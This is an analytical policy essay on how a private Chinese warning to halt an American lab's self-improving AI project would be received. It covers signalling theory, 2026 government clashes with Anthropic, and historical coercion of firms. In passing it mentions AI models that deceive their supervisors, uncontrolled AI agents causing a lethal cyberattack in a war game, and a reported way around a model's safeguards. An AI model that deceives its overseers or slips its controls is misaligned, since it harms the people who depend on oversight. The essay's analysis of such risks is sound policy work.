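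A partial remedy is to decide what would count as evidence before any warning arrives. The national security adviser's staff could write down how likely a bluffer would be to mention a secret date or offer a matching pause, which would make it harder to adjust those estimates later to suit the conclusion they preferred. Jervis also recommends assigning people to argue for unpopular views, and thinks this works better if they hold those views. An office that sincerely believed the Chinese were frightened of uncontrolled AI would be useful in the thirty days after the ambassador's visit, even if it were wrong.

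Different parts of a government also look at different evidence. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports for *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), her study of how British leaders judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She found that leaders relied heavily on vivid personal impressions, including an adversary's tone of voice and mood in private meetings, while intelligence services relied on what they were good at counting, mostly weapons. Both methods failed badly in Britain's assessment of Nazi Germany. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff inferred from the pace of German rearmament that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, while Chamberlain was giving weight to Hitler's private assurances.

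These leaders gave weight to what they were told in private. Framel finds something similar in the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy and Khrushchev knew that the other might bluff in private but still found some of the messages credible. So the president might care a great deal about how the ambassador looked as he read from his sheet, or about what Xi Jinping had said at their last meeting. The intelligence agencies would be more likely to ask what Chinese hackers and missiles could do to the data centre. If the ambassador was visibly nervous and Chinese forces were quiet, the White House could conclude that an attack was coming while intelligence analysts concluded the opposite.

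Yarhi-Milo studied judgments about an adversary's long-term aims. A demand with a thirty-day deadline might produce less disagreement, because everyone would be answering the same question. All three cases also concern Western democracies, because the records of other governments are not open enough. They therefore provide little evidence about whether Chinese leaders would pay the same attention to an American envoy's manner.

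Individual leaders also interpret the same actions differently. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance still saw it as merely opportunistic, while President Carter drastically changed his mind. In the 1980s, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger did not accept Mikhail Gorbachev's substantial concessions as reassurance, though President Reagan eventually did. In a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament, *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* found that how credible they thought a signal was depended on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than on their military or political experience. A sender can do little about this except learn who will read the message.

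Senders may also expect too much from being believed. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) ran three experiments in which some participants signalled their determination by giving up something of value. Participants assigned strong resolve were more likely to do so, as the theory predicts, but recipients did not yield as the senders expected. The Israeli experiment, by contrast, found that costly signals made legislators think the sender was more resolved. The results may differ because the Israeli experiment measured what recipients believed, while Quek also measured what they did. In the worked example, a recipient can raise its estimate of an attack from 27% to 61% and still refuse to halt. Chinese officials who had risked a well-placed spy to make their warning convincing might be surprised when the laboratory moved the work somewhere they could not see it.

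Beijing might then misjudge why the laboratory acted as it did. Jervis argues that governments tend to credit their own influence when another state does what they want and to blame that state's motives when it does not. If the laboratory slowed down because of a technical problem, Beijing would be inclined to think the warning had worked. If the laboratory hardened the project out of fear, Beijing would be inclined to see this as proof of the ambition it already suspected.

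### One attack and several suspects

In Robot Insurgency, another of RAND's "Day After" exercises, players try to choose a response to a huge cyberattack without knowing who is responsible. They act as the US president's senior national security advisers after the attack has taken over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Predd and colleagues describe four runs of the game, held over two months from spring 2025. Two of the groups included current or former senior officials playing roles they knew first-hand.

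The players' preferred response depended on who or what had launched the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to mobilise to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had acted on its own, they thought they would need China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop it spreading. They could not threaten Beijing over Taiwan while asking for its deep cooperation. In the second half of the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were to blame.

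These players were responding to an attack, which made it harder for them to do nothing than a warning would. But the ambassador's sheet raises the same problem in a milder form. An official who thinks Beijing fears uncontrolled AI will want to share information with Chinese experts, while one who expects sabotage will want to keep them all away from the laboratory. Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming also pushed the players towards more aggressive and disruptive responses, and a threat of unspecified "measures" after thirty days could easily have the same effect.

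The players looked for steps worth taking whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous machines. These choices are reasonable, and most of them are forms of hardening. The Americans in the worked example also choose to protect the project after receiving a warning with evidence, because they cannot tell which reading is right.

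## Whether to send the warning to the government or to the laboratory

The ambassador read his sheet to the national security adviser, who does not run the laboratory and may know little about what it did in October. China could have approached the laboratory's chief executive instead. The ideal recipient can stop the project, knows what it is doing, can keep the warning private and has something to bargain with. Neither the government nor the laboratory meets all four conditions in either country.

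### Whether Washington could stop an American laboratory

In 2026 the US government pressed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hard in two separate disputes. Anthropic forbade customers to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", according to a timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which is based on a court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology in a social media post, according to *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* by the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026). In March the Pentagon declared Claude a supply-chain risk and gave its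 offices up to 180 days to remove it.

Like the ambassador, Hegseth made a demand face to face, with a deadline and a penalty. Anthropic did not give in, and three days after the meeting the president posted about the dispute on social media. But the Pentagon was acting as an unhappy customer that could stop buying Claude. It never ordered Anthropic to stop developing the model.

The second dispute came closer to producing a halt. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered even foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and that the company disabled both models for everyone that night. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New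 Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog expressed doubt that the law allowed it.

So American officials can take a frontier model away from its customers in an evening, but they would find it harder to do what the ambassador asked. Export law governs what foreigners receive, so a similar order would lock the laboratory's many foreign researchers out of its models. That would hurt the laboratory, but its American staff and AI agents could go on designing successors. To stop them, the president would need to use some other power, and the company could ask a judge to block its use.

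Judges have disagreed about the government's powers over Anthropic. A court in San Francisco largely sided with the company over its designation as a supply-chain risk, finding that the government had violated the company's free speech, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case. The question is still open nine months after the Pentagon acted, while the ambassador allowed thirty days. Judges often defer to a president who pleads an emergency, so a laboratory could not count on winning, but by going to court it could probably use up much of the month.

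The adviser might also have had no way of knowing about October. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June asks developers to show the government certain models before release. The scheme is voluntary, gives officials access for up to 30 days, and expressly creates no licensing requirement, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the scheme covers, based on whether they have advanced hacking ability. A system that designs its successors inside the laboratory may never be released, so the scheme could miss it. California requires the largest developers to send a state agency summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using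 their own models internally, but those summaries might not reach the White House.

The Cairo Review essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how the June order came about. Public reporting suggested that Amazon's cloud business had told officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Cloud companies, laboratories, intelligence agencies and the White House then seem to have improvised a decision together. The essay concludes that nobody has settled who may delay or restrict a frontier model. An adviser who wanted to comply with the ambassador's demand would have to settle that question first.

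### Whether Beijing could stop a Chinese one

Chinese officials have more ways to make a company obey. The Cairo Review lists cybersecurity reviews, data rules, model registration, control over computing power and instructions through party channels, and argues that Beijing has little need to seize laboratories because it can already steer them. The 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges companies and citizens to support state intelligence work. A firm with at least three Communist Party members is supposed to have a party branch. In November 2020 regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's share offering, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to begin, and Ant did not sue.

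Stopping a share offering is easier than stopping research, which can continue on the same chips under another name. The Cairo Review also argues that Beijing would hesitate to use its full power, because the best laboratories depend on engineers who want room to experiment and could leave. Chinese leaders could halt a project more quickly than American ones, but they would know that halting it heavy-handedly might do lasting damage to a company they need.

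Chinese officials may not know much more than American officials do about what happens inside a Chinese AI laboratory. China's registration rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt research that stays in the laboratory. Officials can ask a laboratory for any information they want, but they have to think to ask. An official who receives an American warning could easily be hearing about the project for the first time.

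Each government probably overestimates the other's control over its AI laboratories. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and reports of Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values constrain it. American analysts often regard Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalised. Delaney treats each country as a single decision-maker when he analyses AI deterrence, but concedes that this fits China better than the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions. A Chinese sender who forgot this would mistake thirty days of American legal argument for defiance.

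Beijing is better placed than Washington to keep the warning quiet. Its officials leak less and its censors can remove any story that gets out, though Beijing might publish the American demand to show that it was being bullied. In Washington, news of India's test preparations reached *The New York Times* five days after the State Department told its embassy to protest.

### The existing channel

The American and Chinese governments now have somewhere to send each other messages about AI. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's text of the agreement. The two are nearly identical, except that the American one says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China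 and the US agree* (2026) adds that the two countries would speed up work on military crisis communications. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

The ambassador's warning may not count as an incident, since nothing has gone wrong yet. Sending it through the channel would bring it to people who already follow the subject, but it could also make the channel less useful. If the channel's first serious use was a threat, American officials might hesitate to use it to admit that one of their own systems had escaped control, because the admission could become grounds for the next threat.

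On 10 June 1967, near the end of the Six-Day War, the Soviet premier, Kosygin, used the Moscow–Washington hotline to warn President Johnson that unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria within hours, "necessary actions will be taken, including military". Johnson did not command the Israeli army, just as the adviser does not command the laboratory, but he sent the Sixth Fleet towards Syria and urged Israel to stop. A ceasefire took effect that day, and the threat may have helped bring it about. But Israel had also just taken the Golan Heights and had little left to gain by fighting on, whereas a laboratory in the middle of a recursion would still have most to gain by continuing.

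A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement does not cover who designs the next AI system. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump rejected global rules. An American envoy in Beijing could therefore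 quote Xi in support of a demand that people stay in charge of AI research, whereas the Chinese ambassador has no similar statement from Trump to quote.

### What only a government can give

In the previous section's worked example, the Americans would halt after a warning with evidence only if Beijing added an inducement worth more than a third of the finished project. Governments can bargain with one another over tariffs, chip controls and a matching halt, but a laboratory can neither offer nor accept most of these. If Beijing offered a chief executive money or access to the Chinese market for secretly slowing his company down, the offer would look like a bribe.

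Governments are not free to offer much either. According to the Cairo Review, sharing even a defensive version of Anthropic's best hacking model with China would be "politically radioactive" in Washington. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

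A government can also stop every laboratory in the country. Suppose the leading American laboratory is three months ahead of the next one. If Beijing persuades only the leader to stop, a competitor reaches the same point three months later. If it persuades Washington, all of them might stop for a year. Beijing then gains more by approaching the laboratory only if the laboratory is over four times as likely to agree as the government. With a lead of one month, it would have to be over twelve times as likely. The leader's executives would also object that stopping alone would give their position to a competitor. Chinese laboratories also compete fiercely, so an American envoy who persuaded just one of them might gain very little time.

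### What a government might do with the news

A government that hears of a project from a foreign rival may decide to take it over. The Cairo Review names several events that could push Washington towards nationalising a laboratory, among them a model that crosses a recognised threshold in autonomous research, a capability jump that officials learn about too late, and a shock from abroad. Officials could face all three at once on reading the ambassador's sheet. Some would want to shut the project down. Others would conclude that anything that frightens China this much must be worth having, and would want to give the project more chips, a guaranteed power supply and a classified building.

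Beijing faces the same temptation. According to the essay, Chinese leaders would probably tighten control over their own firms if they saw American laboratories crossing a dangerous threshold while those firms followed private incentives. An American demand to stop a Chinese project would be almost as useful to them, because it would give them an unusually credible sign that the project works: American intelligence thinks it does.

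The content of the warning affects this risk. A sender that complains the project will bring its owner dominance tells the government how valuable the project is. Evidence that the AI systems have begun hiding things from the people who run them would make taking over the project look much less attractive. A sender that mainly fears dominance has no such evidence to show, so it should worry more about telling a government that may not already know about the project.

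Officials could also fail to pass the message on. Perhaps few people at the laboratory have security clearances, the adviser may fear a leak, and counter-intelligence officers may want to look for a spy before alerting anyone. After the attack on Crocus City Hall, the Kremlin said the presidential administration had never heard of the private American warning. If the adviser kept the ambassador's sheet in a safe for three weeks, the laboratory would carry on as before, and it would look to Beijing as if the project had been told to stop and had refused.

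### Going straight to the laboratory

The laboratory's researchers would understand the warning at once. If Beijing sent evidence that a certain training method produces models that deceive their supervisors, they could try to reproduce the result the same day. Government evaluators would need access to the models, the computing power to run them and probably the researchers' help. The laboratory could also act on its findings just as quickly, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on its Astra model in August.

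Some leaders at the laboratories are also frightened already. OpenAI's chief scientist has asked companies to slow down. The Cairo Review reads Anthropic's June essay on self-improving AI as a sign that leading researchers think a pause should be open for discussion, and notes that an OpenAI vice president, Chris Lehane, has suggested an international body for AI that might include China. A chief executive who wanted to slow down but could not justify it to investors might almost welcome a reason from outside. That reason would have to be the evidence, because investors would be far less sympathetic to a chief executive who said the Chinese embassy had threatened the company.

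Most laboratories would report the contact at once. A company with classified contracts has to report its cleared employees' contacts with suspected foreign intelligence officers. After the disputes of 2026, an American laboratory would have a further motive, because a secret conversation with Beijing would strengthen the case that it is a security risk. A Chinese executive would be in more danger, and would risk prison by keeping a meeting with an American envoy secret. Chinese law requires anyone who discovers espionage to report it promptly, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

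An American executive who wanted to negotiate would have to consider the Logan Act, a 1799 law that makes it a crime for a citizen to correspond with a foreign government, without authority from Washington, with intent to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The executive could safely listen to the ambassador, but offering to stop the work if China dropped its threat would come close to what the law describes. The act exempts citizens seeking redress for an injury that a foreign government has done them, but it is not clear that a threatened injury counts. Prosecutors have obtained only two indictments under the act, in 1803 and 1852, and no convictions. The executive would be very unlikely to go to prison, but the company's lawyers would still tell him to call the government before he replied.

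Proving compliance could cause more legal trouble than promising it. The Commerce Department claimed in June that a foreigner's use of a frontier model could require a licence. A Chinese inspector going through the laboratory's records would be an even clearer case for requiring one.

The laboratory might not treat the message as diplomacy. It has no staff for handling threats from nuclear powers, and criminals who have broken into a company's network also demand that it stop valuable work or suffer unspecified "measures". The security team would handle the message in the same way. Delaney points out that China might claim to have planted malicious code in an American training run without having done so, and that the claim alone could stop the United States from trusting its own models. A laboratory would find that threat much harder to dismiss than a threat of missiles, but it would also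 look exactly like extortion.

### Scientists, banks and a pipelayer

Governments have put pressure on foreign firms and individuals, with mixed results. In July 1962 Egypt tested rockets that German scientists had helped to build, and Israel set out to drive the scientists away. In September Heinz Krug, whose Munich company supplied the programme, disappeared. In November parcel bombs blinded a secretary and killed five Egyptians at a rocket factory. On 2 March 1963 an Israeli agent and an Austrian who had worked for the Egyptians met Heidi Goercke, the daughter of one of the scientists, in a Basel hotel. They told her that her father would be in danger unless he came home. She had already informed the German police, and the Swiss police, who were watching the meeting, arrested both men.

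The private approach to a person therefore became public almost immediately. It also embarrassed Prime Minister Ben-Gurion, who needed good relations with West Germany, and the head of the Mossad, Isser Harel, resigned that month. Most of the Germans had left Egypt by the mid-1960s. The threats surely frightened some of them, but the West German government also helped by finding them good jobs at home. Israel controlled neither Egypt nor the scientists, but it got much of what it wanted once West Germany made them an offer.

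The US Treasury had more success with banks. From 2006, Under Secretary Stuart Levey visited dozens of foreign banks, mostly in private, and explained how Iranian state banks hid their role in payments for weapons and militant groups. He had little need for threats because American regulators had recently fined the Dutch bank ABN AMRO $80 million, partly over dealings with Iran, and every large bank needs access to dollars. Many of the banks he visited reduced or ended their Iranian business before their own governments required it.

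The banks could comply on their own by dropping customers who brought them little profit, and they found Levey's evidence useful. A frontier laboratory told to give up its most important project could not comply on its own, and the evidence would not be useful to it. Iran also kept enriching uranium for years. The Treasury was putting pressure on the nuclear programme's suppliers and had no way to address the programme itself.

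Two American senators sent a blunter warning to a company in 2019. Allseas, based in Switzerland, was laying the last stretch of the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. On 18 December Ted Cruz and Ron Johnson sent its chief executive a letter, which they published, warning of "crushing and potentially fatal legal and economic sanctions" if it continued. Two days later President Trump signed the sanctions into law and Allseas stopped work. The threat was credible because Congress had already passed the law, and the company knew exactly how to avoid the penalty. But Allseas was only a contractor, and Russian ships finished the pipeline in September 2021.

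These two cases suggest that a sender might do better to approach a laboratory's suppliers than the laboratory itself. Washington already puts pressure on suppliers through its November chip rules, which apply to overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms. Beijing could do the same to companies that need Chinese rare earths. However, such pressure slows a project without conveying that it should change its methods. Slowing the project may give little reassurance to a sender that fears an uncontrolled recursion.

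Iran's 2026 threats to technology companies are the closest example in subject but probably the least useful as a model. On 31 March, a month into the war with the United States and Israel, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies, 16 of them American, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. They said attacks on the companies' Middle Eastern sites could begin at 8 p.m. the next day, Quartz reported. The Guards wanted the assassinations of Iranian leaders to stop. According to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*, the Guards accused the companies of helping to design and track the targets. Intel said it was protecting its staff and buildings in the region. Microsoft and Google did not comment.

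None of these companies could have called off the assassinations. The Guards were treating them as hostages for the conduct of two governments, and the companies could only take shelter. Iran's later threats also made companies answerable for a government's actions. In October its security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, told PressTV, an Iranian state broadcaster, that Iran would attack American-linked data centres in the region if the United States struck Iran again, and he repeated the threat on CNN in November (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). Iran has also threatened the Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI backs, according to TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026).

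All these threats were public, and their stated aim was to influence what governments do with weapons. They provide no evidence about a private demand that a laboratory change its research, but they may still affect how such a demand is received. Iranian drones damaged Amazon's sites in March, so an American executive who gets a threatening message from a foreign government will think of these public threats first.

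### Warning both at once

If the ambassador delivered the warning to the White House and a Chinese scientist delivered it to the laboratory on the same morning, each recipient would know that the other had it, so neither the adviser nor the chief executive could shelve it or deny receiving it. The laboratory could start testing the evidence while the government considered the threat.

More people could also leak the warning. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of talking to a journalist within the thirty days, independently of the others, the chance that ten officials all keep the secret is 82%. With another thirty executives, researchers and lawyers, it falls to 45%. A leak would remove much of the advantage of a private warning.

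The government and the laboratory would compare the warnings they received. If the ambassador spoke of Chinese security and the scientist only of runaway AI, the Americans would suspect a ploy, and some would conclude that Beijing was trying to turn a worried laboratory against its own government. That suspicion would be plausible after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Identical wording would avoid the discrepancy, but the laboratory would then receive a threat it cannot answer.

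A better version openly splits the message. The ambassador gives the demand and any offer to the government, tells it that Chinese scientists have technical evidence, and asks permission for them to show it to the laboratory. The laboratory then receives something close to a safety alert, which software engineers in China and the United States already exchange. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba told the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a severe flaw in Log4j, a program used all over the internet, and Apache repaired it. The next month China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months for not promptly reporting the flaw to the ministry as well.

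The American envoy in Beijing has less to gain from approaching the laboratory separately. A Chinese laboratory would tell the authorities anyway, and its staff could suffer for having been contacted. He would do better to ask the Chinese government to bring the laboratory's scientists to a second meeting.

### How the addressee changes the reading

A sender risks less by bluffing to a laboratory than to a government. A laboratory can do little more than improve its security and call the police, so Trager's reason for believing a private threat, that the sender fears countermeasures, is weak here. A failed bluff to a chief executive would also do little harm to the credibility of Beijing's next warning about Taiwan, provided he kept it to himself. An experienced recipient should therefore doubt a threat made only to the laboratory more than the same threat made to the White House. The laboratory's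 managers lack that experience and could trust the threat too much or too little.

The choice of addressee also affects what investigators can learn about Beijing's source. If nobody in the American government, including the adviser, had heard of the October project before the ambassador mentioned it, no American official can have leaked it, and investigators can concentrate on the laboratory and its contractors. If Beijing writes to the laboratory instead, it has to choose a recipient. A letter to the chief executive reveals nothing about the source, but if Beijing sends a message to the private telephone of the one manager who runs the project, the laboratory's security team learns that Beijing has seen an organisation chart.

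A state that had already decided to attack, and wanted to say later that it had tried diplomacy, would approach the government, because talking to a company would not impress its allies or the United Nations. A formal warning to the White House therefore fits the last-step reading slightly better than a warning to the laboratory does. The major exception is a message telling the laboratory's staff to stay away from the data centre after a certain date, similar to the Revolutionary Guards' warning that the companies' employees should leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometre should evacuate. Anyone who read such a message would quickly reject the other readings.

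The choice of addressee matters most if the recipient wants to speed up the project and hide it. A laboratory acting alone can move chips from its customers to its researchers, but only its government can get it priority for new chips and a classified site. Beijing therefore has a reason to warn the laboratory, but only if the laboratory doesn't tell its government. A chief executive who feared a government takeover more than he feared China might hide the warning from Washington while hiding the project from Beijing. When the thirty days ran out, Chinese officials would believe that the United States had refused, even though the president didn't know about the warning.
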